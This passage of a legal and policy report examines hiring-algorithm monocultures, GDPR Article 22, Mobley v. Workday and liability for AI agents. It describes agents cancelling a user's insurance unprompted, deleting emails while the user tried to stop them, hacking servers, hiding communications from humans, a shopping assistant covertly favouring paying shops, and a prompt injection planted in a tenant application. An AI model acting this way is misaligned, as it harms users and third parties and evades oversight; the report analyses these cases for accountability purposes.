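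Suppose the same people apply to three employers, and each employer rejects half of them. If the employers judge independently, one applicant in eight will be rejected by all three (½ × ½ × ½). If they use the same model with the same instruction and cut-off, one in two will be. Each employer rejects half its applicants either way, so none can detect the difference from its own records.

Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, looked for this effect in real job applications, using data from pymetrics, a vendor whose online games measure traits such as attitude to risk and processing speed. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to compare applicants' play with that of at least 50 current employees in the role, then either recommended each applicant or did not. The researchers counted applicants who were not recommended as rejected, because employers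 were unlikely to consider them further. The data cover about 4.2 million applications by 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, from December 2018 to December 2022.

The researchers counted how many people failed to get a recommendation for any position they applied to. This happened to 10% of people who applied to four positions and 4% of those who applied to ten. At every number of applications, the rate was higher than expected if each position had rejected people independently at its actual rate.

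Part of the effect arose because companies shared 42 of the models, so an applicant who applied to two employers with the same model got the same score twice. But very few applicants did so. Most of the effect arose between different pymetrics models, which used the same game results because the vendor stored and reused them for 330 days.

For comparison, the researchers reanalysed an earlier experiment that had sent 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large American companies. In that experiment, the rate of total rejection was about what would be expected if the companies had decided independently. The contrast suggests, but does not prove, that the shared vendor caused the whole excess, because the two datasets differ in the types of job and in what counted as success.

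An applicant who applied for enough jobs could still avoid being rejected everywhere. When the researchers ran 939 people through 495 of the vendor's models, every person received a recommendation from at least 52 of them. But people do not apply for every job. In a more realistic simulation, applicants needed 25 applications to bring the risk of total rejection below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the models' decisions had been independent.

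The pymetrics models each did one job, and they assessed games rather than written applications. The best evidence on language models comes from experiments. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) had 20 models from five companies rate 60 CVs against 30 job descriptions. They simulated a market in which each firm picked one of the models at random and interviewed its top quarter of applicants. With 20 firms judging independently, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interviews (0.75 to the power of 20). In the simulation, around 20% got none. Applicants can therefore be rejected by every employer even when the employers do not all use the same model.

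In *Monocultural Biases*, Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) investigated where the agreement comes from. They compared the raw versions of ten openly available models from different companies with their post-trained versions, which had further training to follow instructions and give useful answers. Each model chose between two invented candidates for a vacancy, and the researchers varied one candidate's apparent race, sex and age while keeping everything else the same. They counted a candidate as excluded if at least nine of the ten models chose them less than half the time.

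Post-training raised the exclusion rate from 5.6% to 17.3%. Most of the increase came from the models agreeing more about candidates' skills and work history, which employers would welcome. But the post-trained models excluded about 20% of older candidates, compared with 14.5% of younger ones. Post-training moved eight of the ten models against older candidates, so switching suppliers would often not have helped.

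These models were small enough to run on a single chip, and the invented profiles contained less detail than a real CV, so the percentages may not carry over to frontier models. But there is little reason to expect the agreement to disappear in larger models. Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models made more similar mistakes, even when different companies had built them.

None of these figures measures wrongful refusals. Ten employers may all reject someone because she cannot do the job, and Bommasani and colleagues had no independent measure of applicants' ability. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) cautions against condemning monoculture merely by analogy with crops, where planting a single species risks losing the whole harvest. Algorithms may also be more consistent than the human judgement they replace. Kim and colleagues discuss earlier theoretical work suggesting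 that applicants could benefit on average, because those who receive offers get more of them and can choose where to work. But a better average does not help an applicant whom every employer rejects, and if the reason is a flaw in the model, no employer is left who might hire her despite it.

Human review helps with this, because a recruiter who reads the application properly makes a judgement that does not depend on the model. But the applicant has to ask each employer separately, and each reviewer sees only one refusal. Bone and colleagues conclude that testing models one at a time is not enough, and want central regulators to measure how far different firms' biases coincide.

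### Reaching the vendor and the provider

Article 22 can apply to a company other than the one that makes the final decision. In SCHUFA, the CJEU applied it to the agency that made the score, although a bank had refused the loan. SCHUFA was a controller because it kept its own files on people and scored them for its own business. A recruitment vendor that scores applications only as an employer instructs it can argue that it is a processor. That argument is weaker if the vendor builds its own database of candidates or uses the applications for its own purposes.

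American courts are approaching the question through discrimination law, in *Mobley v. Workday*. Chang's *Algorithm as Agent* sets out the history of the case. Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty with a disability, says he applied for more than a hundred jobs at companies that screened applicants through Workday's software. All of them rejected him, often within minutes. In February 2023 he sued Workday but none of the employers.

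Workday is not the employer for any of these jobs, but the federal statutes also cover "any agent" of an employer. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination but let the disparate-impact claims continue, which concern practices that fall more heavily on a protected group, regardless of intent. She reasoned that the software, as Mobley described it, was not "simply implementing in a rote way the criteria that employers set forth" but took part in the decision by recommending some candidates and rejecting others. By contrast, she said, if an employer used a spreadsheet to filter out everyone over forty, the spreadsheet's maker would not be an agent. According to Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026), the court wanted partly to avoid loopholes in liability, much the same concern the CJEU had in SCHUFA.

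In May 2025 Judge Lin gave preliminary approval for a nationwide group of applicants to pursue the age claim together, and Workday disclosed that it had processed about 1.1 billion applications during the relevant period. In January 2026, HR Dive reports, the company argued that the federal age discrimination statute does not allow job applicants to bring disparate-impact claims. The judge disagreed, and in March Workday asked for permission to appeal immediately. In June she rejected most of Workday's latest request to dismiss parts of the case, in a ruling that the law firm Duane Morris describes as mainly procedural.

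No court has found that Workday was an agent or that its software discriminated. The rulings so far decide only that Mobley's allegations, if true, could make the company liable. Chang expects the case to reach summary judgment (a ruling without a full trial) within the next few years. If Mobley wins, Workday could have to pay damages and change its software for every customer, which a review at one employer cannot achieve, but applicants would not each get a fresh human assessment.

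The reasoning in *Mobley* extends less easily to a model provider. Chang argues that liability should fall on whoever has received the power to decide. Under that test, a company that publishes its model's weights is not an agent of an employer that downloads them, because the employer has delegated nothing to it. Chang also cites *Walters v. OpenAI*, a defamation case that a Georgia court decided in OpenAI's favour in May 2025. A journalist had asked ChatGPT a question and recognised within about an hour and a half that the answer was false. Chang argues that the journalist remained the decision-maker throughout.

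The case is harder when a provider runs the model on its own servers and returns the bookkeeper's score to the vendor. Her lawyers could argue that the employer delegated the screening to the vendor, which delegated most of it to the provider. If the vendor's instruction amounts to little more than "score this applicant", the model does the work that made Workday look like an agent. California's employment regulations of October 2025 might help her, because they define an agent as anyone who acts on an employer's behalf "directly or indirectly" in a function that employers traditionally perform, including through automated systems.

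The provider has the stronger argument. It agreed to return text in response to whatever its customers send, not to select staff for an employer it may never have heard of. The vendor decided to score applicants and wrote the instruction, and the employer set the cut-off. SCHUFA, by comparison, knew what lenders used its scores for. To hold the provider liable, a court would have to stretch "agent" to cover a general supplier, and much the same reasoning would then apply to the company that rents out the servers. This would change if the provider sold its own recruitment service, because employers would then delegate the screening to it directly, as Workday's customers allegedly did.

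## AI agents acting on a user's behalf

The recruitment software that rejected the bookkeeper only compared her score with the employer's cut-off. An AI agent starts from a goal and works out the steps itself, often without asking its user again. Article 22 of the GDPR assumes that someone can identify the decision. After an agent has taken thirty steps in four minutes, it can be hard to tell which of them was the decision, who made it, and when anyone could have objected.

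### From one instruction to many choices

*Agentic AI* (Darous, 2026), an article from the CNIL's innovation laboratory, describes how an agent works. A language model divides a request into steps. For each step, it can send a command to a tool, such as an email program or a shop's website, and it uses the result to choose what to do next. Some systems stop for the user's approval along the way. In larger systems, a coordinating agent assigns parts of the work to specialised agents, such as one that writes code and another that makes payments.

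Suppose a woman tells her AI agent to cut her household bills by €100 a month. The agent reads her bank statements and sorts her regular payments into essential and optional. It classes her home insurance, which costs €31 a month, as optional. It first cancels two streaming services and a gym membership, which saves €72 and leaves it €28 short. It then logs in to the insurer's website with her password, selects the option to end the policy, and confirms.

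Only that final click changed her legal position under the insurance contract. But the agent made the decisive choice earlier, when it classed the insurance as an optional payment, because the savings target then made cancellation almost inevitable. In SCHUFA, the CJEU accepted that a credit score produced at an early step could itself be the decision if a later step drew strongly on it. By the same reasoning, the sorting of her payments might be the decision here. A court would more probably treat the whole run as one automated process and judge it by its result. Nobody would then need to identify the decisive step, but it would still be unclear whose decision it was.

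Several parties could be responsible for the decision. The user set the goal, the company that sells the agent determined which actions it may take without asking, and another company may have trained the model that sorted the payments. The agent is not a legal person, so it cannot have a legal duty to answer for the decision.

She also had no good moment to object. Until the agent confirmed the cancellation, there was nothing to contest, and she did not know her insurance was at stake. A few minutes after the confirmation, the policy had ended.

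Unless somebody kept a log, it may be impossible to find out afterwards why the agent called the insurance optional. In their joint note *IA agentique et protection des données personnelles* (2026), the CNIL (the French data protection regulator) and CIANum (France's advisory council on AI and digital affairs) explain that an agent works from a "context", which holds its instructions and its exchanges with other agents and services. The system deletes this context when the task ends, although some information may pass into a longer-term memory.

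Running the task again may not help either. With the employer's ranking, one could change a single item in an application and see whether the applicant's rank changed. But the Spanish data protection authority (AEPD) points out in *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026) that even a delayed reply from an outside service can lead an agent to take different steps. A second run might therefore keep the insurance and cancel something else.

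### An agent that cancels its user's insurance

Three weeks later a burst pipe floods the woman's flat, and she discovers that she has no cover. The cancellation appears to meet all three conditions of Article 22. It was a decision about an identified person, no human checked it, and it ended a contract, which is a legal effect.

The user who signed away her redundancy claims on a model's advice fell outside Article 22 because she had made the decision herself. This case is less clear, because the woman never chose to end her insurance policy. The agent cancelled it through her account, acting on her instruction. The insurer can fairly reply that it made no decision and only processed a cancellation it received from a customer.

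That leaves the company that sells the agent, which has to answer her only if it is the controller. The woman chose the purpose of the processing, and the company chose most of the means. When a firm supplies an agent as a service to an organisation, the AEPD treats the firm as a processor, which does not have to answer the people affected. If the same analysis applied here, the woman would be the controller for her own cancellation, and the duty to provide a human review would fall on her.

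The law avoids that absurdity, though without helping her, by exempting an individual's "purely personal or household activity" from the GDPR. Managing one's own bills is a clear example. The exemption covers the woman but not the company, because under the preamble the GDPR still applies to controllers and processors that provide the means for household processing. The company must therefore keep her data secure and handle it lawfully, but it is uncertain whether it also counts as the controller of the cancellation. The AEPD expressly left domestic use out of its guidance, adding only that such use may also raise compliance issues.

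If a court did treat the company as the controller, the cancellation would be lawful only under an exception in Article 22(2), and two might fit. The company could argue that automated decisions are necessary to perform its contract with her, since she pays for an agent to avoid dealing with each bill herself. This argument is stronger than the online lender's argument for rejecting applicants automatically, because automation is the service she bought. It still does not show that the agent had to end an insurance policy without her confirmation, which she could have given in ten seconds by replying to a message.

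Consent is a weaker ground. When the user installed the agent in March, she ticked a box allowing it to act on her accounts. Consent under the GDPR must be specific and informed, and Article 22 also requires it to be explicit. That general permission is poor evidence that she agreed in June to lose her home insurance.

Either exception would entitle her to human intervention. An employee of the company could read the log, agree that the agent had misread her instruction, and apologise. But only the insurer could restore the policy, and a new one would not pay for the flood. She would probably do better with a claim for breach of contract. The CNIL and CIANum note that the EU abandoned its proposed directive on AI liability in 2025, so in France such cases fall under the general rules on fault, contract and defective products.

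Agents also make it harder to know whether a person has consented. The AEPD warns that an agent might give consent or enter into a contract on its user's behalf by mistake, to gain access to a service such as a news site, or because an attacker has manipulated it. For example, the woman's agent might apply for a replacement policy from an insurer whose form asks her to accept fully automated decisions. If the agent ticks the box, the insurer will believe that it has her explicit consent and can refuse her automatically, even though she never saw the question. The AEPD says organisations should not let agents give consent without some form of control, but an insurer may be unable to tell who filled in the form.

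### A landlord's agent that passes over an applicant

In the insurance case, the person affected was the agent's own user, but many of the people an agent affects have no connection with it. Suppose a landlord asks his agent to find a reliable tenant for a flat and arrange three viewings. Sixty people write. The agent reads their messages, looks each of them up online, and invites three. It sends nothing to the other 57. One of them is a nurse with a steady income, whom the agent rejected because it found a report of unpaid debts about someone else with the same name.

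In *Data protection and privacy risks*, the UK Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) gives a similar example, in which a lettings company's AI agent uses incorrect information to assess a would-be tenant's reliability. Existing systems may use only sources the company has approved. A future agent could gather data from a vast number of sources and draw inferences from them, which would make both the original mistake and its effects difficult to find and correct.

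Nobody refused the nurse anything, but the CJEU's broad concept of a decision could well include silence, unusual as that would be. The nurse's case resembles that of the 190 job applicants who were rejected without the recruiter ever reading about them. The landlord relied only on the agent's shortlist, and glancing at all 60 names before approving it would probably not have been enough human involvement to change the analysis.

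Whether the decision significantly affected the nurse is more debatable, since she lost the chance to view one flat and may find another next week. Following the EU authorities' 2017 guidelines, the AEPD asks whether a decision could significantly affect someone's circumstances, behaviour or choices, affect them for a long time or permanently, or lead to exclusion or discrimination. One unanswered message might not meet that test where flats are easier to find, but being shut out of viewings in a city with few vacant flats could, especially if many landlords use similar agents that all find the same report.

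The landlord is the controller here because he decided to look for a tenant and to use an agent. The household exemption is unlikely to protect him, because it covers activities with no connection to a professional or commercial activity, and he is letting the flat for money. The CJEU has also read the exemption narrowly, refusing in *Ryneš* (2014) to apply it to a man whose home security camera also filmed the public footpath. A student who asks an agent to choose a flatmate has a much stronger claim to the exemption. An applicant the student's agent ignores is in the same position as the nurse, but she may have no rights under the GDPR against the student.

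Neither of the two likely exceptions applies to the landlord. The nurse did not consent to an automated decision, since she thought she was writing to a person. Automating the choice of tenant was convenient but hardly necessary, because he could have read 60 messages in an evening. So if Article 22 applies, he has breached it, and the nurse should not need to ask for a review. In Britain he could probably have automated the selection lawfully if he had told her about it and let her contest the result.

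All of this depends on the nurse finding out that software was involved. Unlike Uber's blocked drivers, she has no sign of it. She knows only that a landlord did not write back, which happens to most people who look for a flat. The ICO calls it "invisible processing" when people cannot exercise their rights because they do not know that an organisation is using their information. The law requires the landlord to tell her, but an organisation that collects data from a source other than the person concerned has a reasonable period in which to tell them, and a flat can be let within a day.

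Even if she learns what happened and complains within the week, another tenant may have signed the lease. The landlord could then reread her application and agree that she would have been an excellent tenant, but he could not give her the flat. She can still have the false report corrected if she can find out where the first agent got it, and that may help with the next landlord's agent.

### Guidance from three authorities

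The three authorities published their views within seven months of each other, in documents that do not bind courts. The ICO's report came first, in January 2026. The ICO describes its contents as "early thoughts", and A&O Shearman's *The Future Of Agentic AI And Its Data Protection Implications* notes that the report is not formal guidance. The AEPD issued its guidelines in February. The CNIL and CIANum followed in July with a note, at the end of which they concede that the question is unresolved.

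They agree that responsibility stays with the organisation that uses the agent. The ICO foresees that some organisations may try to blame the agent for errors, and it rejects that excuse. It accepts that developers and deployers do not fully control an agent's behaviour, but they decide whether to deploy it and how much risk to tolerate. This is a convincing reason to hold a lettings company responsible, but a less convincing one for the woman who lost her insurance, because she chose to use an agent without any means of judging the risk. The ICO doubts that members of the public know enough to apply controls to an agent without help, and it expects suppliers to build them in before sale.

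The AEPD is the most precise on the scope of Article 22. It states that using an agent may involve automation without an automated decision in the article's sense. Its example is an agent that searches the internet for events and sends employees summaries based on their declared interests, which does not significantly change anyone's position.

The AEPD also recognises that agents can harm people through actions that are not decisions about them. An agent with access to email might send a customer's file to the wrong company. The customer can complain about the loss of confidentiality, but she cannot contest the action under Article 22, because the agent did not assess her or decide anything about her. For such actions, the AEPD asks organisations to manage the risk in advance and design agents so that certain actions can be reversed.

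The CNIL and CIANum concentrate on human involvement. They write that when many agents contribute to a task, it is difficult to judge how far anyone really supervised the outcome, and that a purely formal sign-off is not enough to avoid Article 22. They cite SCHUFA for this requirement, although the 2017 guidelines are the better authority. The French note is more original on the practical problem of exercising rights. Data may pass through several agents, memories and outside services, so a person may not know which agent collected information about her, where it is now, or which controller to ask. The CNIL and CIANum suggest recommendations for each sector on when agents' work falls under Article 22 and what supervision should involve.

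The Spanish and French authorities both want particular care with irreversible actions. The AEPD recommends human approval before an agent takes such actions, which include permanently deleting data, sending messages and making payments. The CNIL and CIANum describe an employee whose agent deleted many of her work emails while she struggled to stop it remotely. The press report they cite identifies her as a director at Meta working on alignment, which means making AI systems behave as intended. The two French bodies recommend human approval for critical actions and a stop button that lets the user interrupt an agent at any time.

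### Agency law and economics

The authorities approach agents through data protection law, focusing on who is responsible for processing someone's data. In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2025) instead asks what an agent owes the person it works for. Kolt, a law professor at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, combines the economics of principal–agent problems with the common law of agency. The first studies the problems that arise when people delegate work to someone who has different incentives and whom they cannot fully observe. The second governs people who act for others, such as lawyers and company directors.

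His running example is a user who tells an agent to make $1 million on a retail web platform in a few months, starting with $100,000. The instruction leaves almost everything open, including which platform to use, what transactions to make, and which customers to approach and how. Agency law has long dealt with gaps like these. According to the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential American summary of the law, an agent must interpret instructions reasonably in light of what the principal wants, and must sometimes go back and ask.

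Applied to the cancelled insurance, this gives a better test than Article 22 does. The question is whether someone told to cut household bills could reasonably infer that she was free to leave the home uninsured. It does not matter which of the thirty steps was the decision, or whether the agent's company is a controller. A human assistant who cancelled the insurance without asking would very likely have exceeded her authority. Kolt discusses research on agents that are uncertain about their users' goals and are therefore more likely to ask for clarification, though he notes that too many questions defeat the purpose of delegating.

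Kolt identifies three further problems. First, a user often cannot tell beforehand whether a general-purpose agent is good at a specialised task, or afterwards whether it did the task well. Human agents must disclose material facts that they know, but what an AI agent "knows" and whether it reports this accurately are open scientific questions. Second, human agents owe loyalty to their principals. An AI agent may have no interests of its own, but it can act against its user's interests, for example by using her confidential information to produce marketing or train new models. Third, agents can create other agents. A human agent who appoints a subagent is responsible to the principal for what the subagent does, and Kolt asks when an AI agent should be allowed to appoint one.

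The usual ways to control human agents are incentives, monitoring and enforcement. Kolt argues that these may not work for AI agents that make uninterpretable decisions at unprecedented speed and scale. He concludes that governing AI agents will require new technical and legal infrastructure, built on principles of inclusivity, visibility and liability. He admits that translating a duty of loyalty into software is far from straightforward.

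Agency law has a more basic limit for the people in this report who ask for reviews. It mainly protects the principal, and the nurse was not the principal. An agent perfectly loyal to the landlord might still have passed her over, since he had three good candidates and lost nothing by ignoring a fourth. Kolt's principle of inclusivity is meant to take account of people other than the user, including society at large, but it is a proposal for designing and regulating agents and does not give the nurse a claim.

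### Approval, limits, logs and undo periods

Kolt quotes the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who warned in 1960 that if a machine acts so fast and irrevocably that people cannot step in, they had better be quite sure that the purpose they put into it is the one they really want. Users cannot be that sure, so the alternative is to slow the machine down at certain points or limit what it can do. Several such controls already exist, and each would have worked in some of the cases above and failed in others.

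Human approval before consequential steps would have saved the insurance. The AEPD would require it for high-impact and irreversible actions and for unusual behaviour, such as an agent opening a database unrelated to its task. But someone has to list the consequential steps in advance, and the list will be incomplete. No checkpoint would have caught the failure to answer the nurse, because it was not a step. Approval also leaves the choice to the user, who may have little reason to protect anyone else. And users get used to approving. If the agent had presented its savings as a single list with one button, the woman might have pressed it without noticing the fourth item.

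A spending limit is simpler. In the ICO's example, an agent may buy things up to a certain amount and must ask permission to spend more. This guards against a single expensive mistake, and a cumulative limit also guards against many small ones. Neither limit would have helped the woman whose insurance was cancelled, because cancelling it costs no money.

The AEPD also describes a security rule, the Rule of 2, under which an agent should do at most two of three things: process material from untrusted sources, have access to sensitive information, and act without human supervision. The landlord's agent does all three if it reads strangers' emails, can open his files and sends replies by itself. An applicant could hide an instruction in her message telling the agent to put her first or forward her the other applications. Requiring the landlord to approve each outgoing message would block much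 of this, but it would not have helped the nurse, whom the agent ignored because of an ordinary error about a name.

Without a log of what an agent did, people have little to contest, although logs do not themselves prevent harm. The CNIL and CIANum want users to be able to see, for each task, which personal data the system used, which agents and outside services took part, what they exchanged, and in what order. Such a log would show that the landlord's agent had opened a page about somebody else's debts. But the log would belong to the landlord, and the nurse does not know that it exists. Organisations may not read their own logs either. The ICO is unsure whether they will be able to monitor growing numbers of agents effectively, and suggests that they may need supervisor agents, which can also make mistakes. The AEPD warns that detailed logs can turn into close surveillance of the people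 who use the agent.

The last option is to delay or reverse the action. The agent could hold the cancellation for 48 hours and tell the woman about it, or the insurer could let customers withdraw a cancellation within two weeks. This suits deletions, cancelled contracts and closed accounts. It can't take back a message that someone has already read, and it protects only people who hear about the action before the time runs out. The woman found out after three weeks, too late for a two-week withdrawal period. For the nurse, an undo period would work only if the landlord told all 57 applicants that he had passed them over and kept the flat empty while they replied, which few landlords would agree to do.

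Some mix of setting limits, approving steps and reading logs would often help an agent's user more than a later review, because these controls work while the outcome can still change. Other people affected by the agent's actions gain much less, because they do not have these controls and depend on someone else to consider their interests.

### Break-ins by agents

In both examples, an agent acted on one identifiable person's contract or application, but agents can also do harm without making a decision about anyone. Kolt cites several studies in which AI agents hacked websites on their own. Similarly, while an AI company is testing its agents' cybersecurity skills, some of them could break into another firm's servers.

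The AI company was running the agents, so the responsible organisation is easy to name. But the agents made no decision about a person, such as whether someone was creditworthy or suitable for a job. The most obvious victim is a company, and Article 22 protects only human beings. Even if the victim could ask for a human review, it is hard to see what the reviewer would reconsider, since the break-in clearly should not have happened.

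A break-in at a European health insurer would affect individuals more directly, because the insurer's records are about them. If an agent opened a patient's file, it would affect her without deciding anything about her entitlements, premiums or treatment. She would want to know what the agent had seen and whether it had passed anything on. The GDPR requires organisations to secure personal data and to notify the people concerned after a serious breach, whether or not anyone has taken a decision. A right to human review would add nothing, because a reviewer could not undo the agent's access to her file.

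Controls on agents' actions, such as approval steps and logs, would be more relevant, but only if they worked. They cover only the actions that pass through them. The ICO warns that agents increasingly communicate with one another out of human sight, which makes it harder to know what they are doing with people's information.

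## Harms with no identifiable claimant

A health insurer can at least identify and notify a patient whose file an AI agent opened, but some harms from AI leave no identifiable person to notify, so nobody can request a review. A claimant may be missing for several reasons, and a remedy for one may do nothing about the others.

### Individual, collective and societal harm

*Beyond the individual* (Smuha, 2021) sorts the harms of AI by whose interests they damage. Its main example is a facial recognition system that is biased against people of colour. If the police stop a man because the system has mistaken him for a suspect, he suffers an individual harm. Collective harm is the sum of such harms to everyone in the group, who may be strangers to one another. Everyone, including people the system never scans, also shares an interest in living in a society that treats its citizens equally, and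 damage to that interest is a societal harm.

Smuha's other examples are similar. Political messages that AI tailors to each voter's weaknesses can change an election, which affects people who never saw the messages. When officials rely on systems they cannot assess, they become less accountable for the legality of their decisions, which weakens the rule of law even for people who never deal with those officials.

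The distinction between collective and societal harm matters in court, even though societal harm could be seen as collective harm to a very large group. A judge can divide a collective harm into individual ones, for example by ordering the police to release detainees one at a time. She cannot do this with a societal harm such as an unfair election, because no order can remedy it for a single voter.

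Smuha gives three reasons why remedies that depend on individuals tend to miss societal harm. People often do not know that an AI system has harmed them, or cannot prove it, because organisations disclose so little about the systems they use (the "knowledge gap problem"). Those who do know may find the harm too small to justify a challenge (the "threshold problem"). Others have agreed to the practice in return for a benefit such as a free service, and have little reason to care how it affects anyone else (the "egocentrism problem").

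Societal harm also tends to appear late and to come from many sources. Public debate may change a good deal if 500 newspapers let a model write their headlines, but it hardly changes if only one does, so each of the 500 editors can truthfully say that her own paper made no difference.

### One person's data, another person's harm

The egocentrism problem is clearest with personal data. Viljoen (2021), in *A Relational Theory of Data Governance*, argues that technology companies collect data mainly to learn how people resemble one another, so they can apply what they learn from some people to others.

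In her example, a former gang member called Adam regrets his past and uploads pictures of his tattoos to a website for enthusiasts, labelling them as gang tattoos. A company buys the website, trains recognition software on the pictures and supplies the software to the police. The police then detain Ben, who has the same tattoo. Adam agreed to share the pictures and approves of what the company did with them, so stronger data rights for Adam would not help Ben, because Adam would not use those rights. Viljoen contrasts this with a version in which the authorities photograph Adam's tattoos while he is in custody. A right to refuse would probably protect both men then, since Adam would want to use it.

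Viljoen calls the relation between Adam and the company that holds his pictures "vertical", and the relation between Adam and everyone who shares his tattoo, including Ben, "horizontal". Data protection law deals mostly with vertical relations. It gives Adam rights against the company, but gives Ben no say in whether Adam hands over the pictures.

Ben can at least contest his own detention. But as in the bookkeeper's case, a successful review would leave the software unchanged, and the police could use it the next day on another man with the same tattoo.

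Horizontal effects can be very large. Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, gathered Facebook data through an app that about 270,000 people downloaded. The app also collected data on their friends, so the company obtained the profiles of about 87 million users, roughly 320 for each person who installed it. Viljoen concludes that individual rights cannot represent everyone with an interest in such data, and that more democratic institutions should govern its collection and use.

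### Losses too small to claim

Suppose ten million people use a shopping assistant built on a general-purpose model. The company that sells it takes commission from certain shops, and the assistant slightly favours their goods without disclosing this. This costs each user €2, or €20 million in total, every year.

To get her €2 back, a user would have to find her receipts, work out what she should have paid and write to the company. This would take about €50 worth of her time, so even if she were certain to win, she would end up €48 worse off. So nobody claims, and the company keeps the money. If all ten million users did claim, they would spend €500 million worth of time to recover €20 million.

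Article 22 of the GDPR would not help people who were each overcharged €2, because an overcharge that small is not a legal or similarly significant effect. That condition protects companies from trivial complaints, but it depends on the effect on each person, not the total loss.

Something like this may already be happening. *Beyond Accuracy* (Li, Yi and Chen, 2025) describes OpenAI's experiments with product recommendations in ChatGPT, and users' reports that ChatGPT had suggested a nutrition programme during a conversation about sushi. An OpenAI engineer attributed such cases to hallucination. Li and colleagues reply that a commercial motive is technically difficult to rule out. A user who sees one odd recommendation cannot tell whether it had a commercial motive.

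### Harms that the victim cannot discover

People who never connect a loss with AI do not make a claim, even if the loss is large. Li and colleagues cite research suggesting that language models may give worse answers to questions with poor grammar or typing errors. Suppose a tenant who writes English badly asks a chatbot whether her landlord can keep her €1,200 deposit, and it says he probably can. Her neighbour asks the same question in polished English. The chatbot tells him that the landlord has missed a legal deadline, and he gets his deposit back.

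The tenant's loss is easily large enough to justify a €50 complaint, but she knows of no reason to make one. The nurse looking for a flat at least knew that a landlord had not replied. The tenant has seen only her own answer, which was fluent and polite, and as far as she knows, the landlord caused her loss.

Telling people they are dealing with AI does not solve this, since the tenant already knew that. To find out, she would need to compare her answer with those other people received. The provider could do that, as could a researcher who sent the model the same questions in good and bad English, but a single user has no practical way to do so.

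### Damage to shared knowledge

The tenant and the shoppers have each lost money, whether or not they know it. But nobody owns a share of public debate or of a society's shared knowledge, so damage to these is not an identifiable person's loss.

Li and colleagues are concerned about what happens when very many people take their questions to a few similar models. They cite a comparison of 21 models from seven providers, which found measurable political leanings. They also describe an experiment in which 293 people wrote stories with or without help from AI. The stories written with help were more fluent but more alike. Another concern is what other researchers have called the "reuse paradox". Models draw on shared sources such as Wikipedia, but people who get their answers from a model have less reason to contribute to Wikipedia, so it may decline.

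None of this requires a model to state anything false. Li and colleagues use the term "accuracy paradox" for the possibility that efforts to make models more accurate will create or worsen other harms. For example, people check a model less as it becomes more reliable, so they are more likely to miss the errors that remain and to accept any slant in its answers.

Article 22 of the GDPR arguably does not cover a chatbot's influence on public opinion, for two reasons. It requires a legal or similarly significant effect on an individual, which excludes harm spread thinly across society. It also applies to decisions, and a model can influence people's opinions without anyone making a decision about them. Suppose a million voters ask a chatbot about a referendum and it always puts the same side's arguments first. Even if one voter obtained a human review, the reviewer would read one answer, find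 every statement in it correct and see nothing to change. The right to correct inaccurate data would not help either, because the answer contains no false data about the voter.

The GDPR also requires organisations to assess risky processing in advance. Li and colleagues think these assessments could address part of the problem, but point out that the assessments also concern risks to individuals' rights.

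Li and colleagues' argument about the law is stronger than their evidence that people's views are converging. Finding a political leaning in a model does not show that voters have changed their minds, and a story-writing experiment provides little evidence about elections. Li and colleagues accept that personalised answers may drive groups of users apart while common defaults draw them together, and that the two effects might cancel out. Even if the damage were severe, no voter could show which part of it she had suffered.

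### Victims of a risk that has not materialised

Some of the most serious harms from frontier models have not happened and may never happen. Suppose a provider releases a model with a one in a thousand chance each year of helping someone cause a disaster that kills 100,000 people. That is 100 deaths a year on average, although in almost every year nobody dies.

If a model is expected to harm about 100 people a year, and any of the EU's roughly 450 million inhabitants could be among them, each person's risk is about one in 4.5 million a year. A court is unlikely to treat so small a risk as an injury to any particular person. Some of the victims may not have been born when the model is released.

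A good investigator could discover the tenant's loss, but no investigator could identify the victims of a disaster that has not occurred. A law that relies on claimants can therefore be used on their behalf only after the disaster has harmed them.

### Claims by associations under the GDPR

An association can act for many people at once, as the Ligue des droits de l'Homme did for Uber's drivers. In the 43 disputes that Pi and colleagues studied, people usually brought their own challenges when the harm to them was tangible, and public-interest groups sometimes acted for whole populations when the harm was diffuse or hard to attribute. The study covers only disputes in which somebody made a specific demand, so it cannot show how often harm led to no demand.

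Article 80 of the GDPR provides for two kinds of representation. Under its first paragraph, a person can authorise a non-profit organisation to complain or sue on her behalf. This spares her the work, but she still has to know about the harm and care enough to authorise an organisation. The second paragraph allows EU member states to let such organisations act without anyone's authorisation, so the protection depends on where the organisation brings its case.

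The main ruling on Article 80(2) of the GDPR is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Meta Platforms Ireland Limited v Bundesverband der Verbraucherzentralen und Verbraucherverbände* (2022). The German federation of consumer organisations had sued Meta, without a request from any user, over how Facebook informed users about the data that free games on its platform would collect. The court held that an association can describe a category or group of people concerned instead of identifying them beforehand. The association also does not have to prove that anyone suffered actual harm, only claim that the processing is liable to affect the GDPR rights of identified or identifiable people.

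This addresses much of the problem of undiscovered harm, because an association can test a product itself and go to court over what it finds, even if no user has noticed anything. It also helps with small losses, because one organisation bears the cost of the case. The judges observed that such an action could prevent many infringements and be more effective than one brought by a single person.

An association that acts without authorisation from the people affected can get a practice stopped, but under the GDPR's preamble it may not claim compensation on their behalf. Users of the shopping assistant might therefore stop losing money without recovering what they had already lost. Article 80 covers complaints and lawsuits but not requests for human review. An association could sue an employer for failing to offer applicants a review, but it could not ask a recruiter to reconsider the bookkeeper's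 application unless she wanted it to.

The association cannot bring a claim over damage to public debate, because it must still point to processing that is liable to affect somebody's rights over personal data. A slanted answer about a referendum does not usually affect those rights. Nor does a model's ability to help someone cause a disaster, which has little to do with how the provider handles anyone's data.

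### The Representative Actions Directive

A separate EU law on group claims does allow compensation. *Directive (EU) 2020/1828*, usually called the Representative Actions Directive, has required every member state since June 2023 to let approved organisations sue businesses on behalf of consumers. The organisation can seek an injunction to stop a practice, or redress such as compensation or a refund. The business must have infringed one of the EU laws listed in an annex to the directive. These include the GDPR and, since a later amendment, the AI Act (European Commission, *Article 110*).

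To get an injunction, the organisation does not need consumers to sign up, and it does not have to prove that anyone lost money or that the business acted intentionally or negligently. If the shopping assistant's hidden preference breaks consumer law, a court could stop the practice for all ten million users without hearing from any of them.

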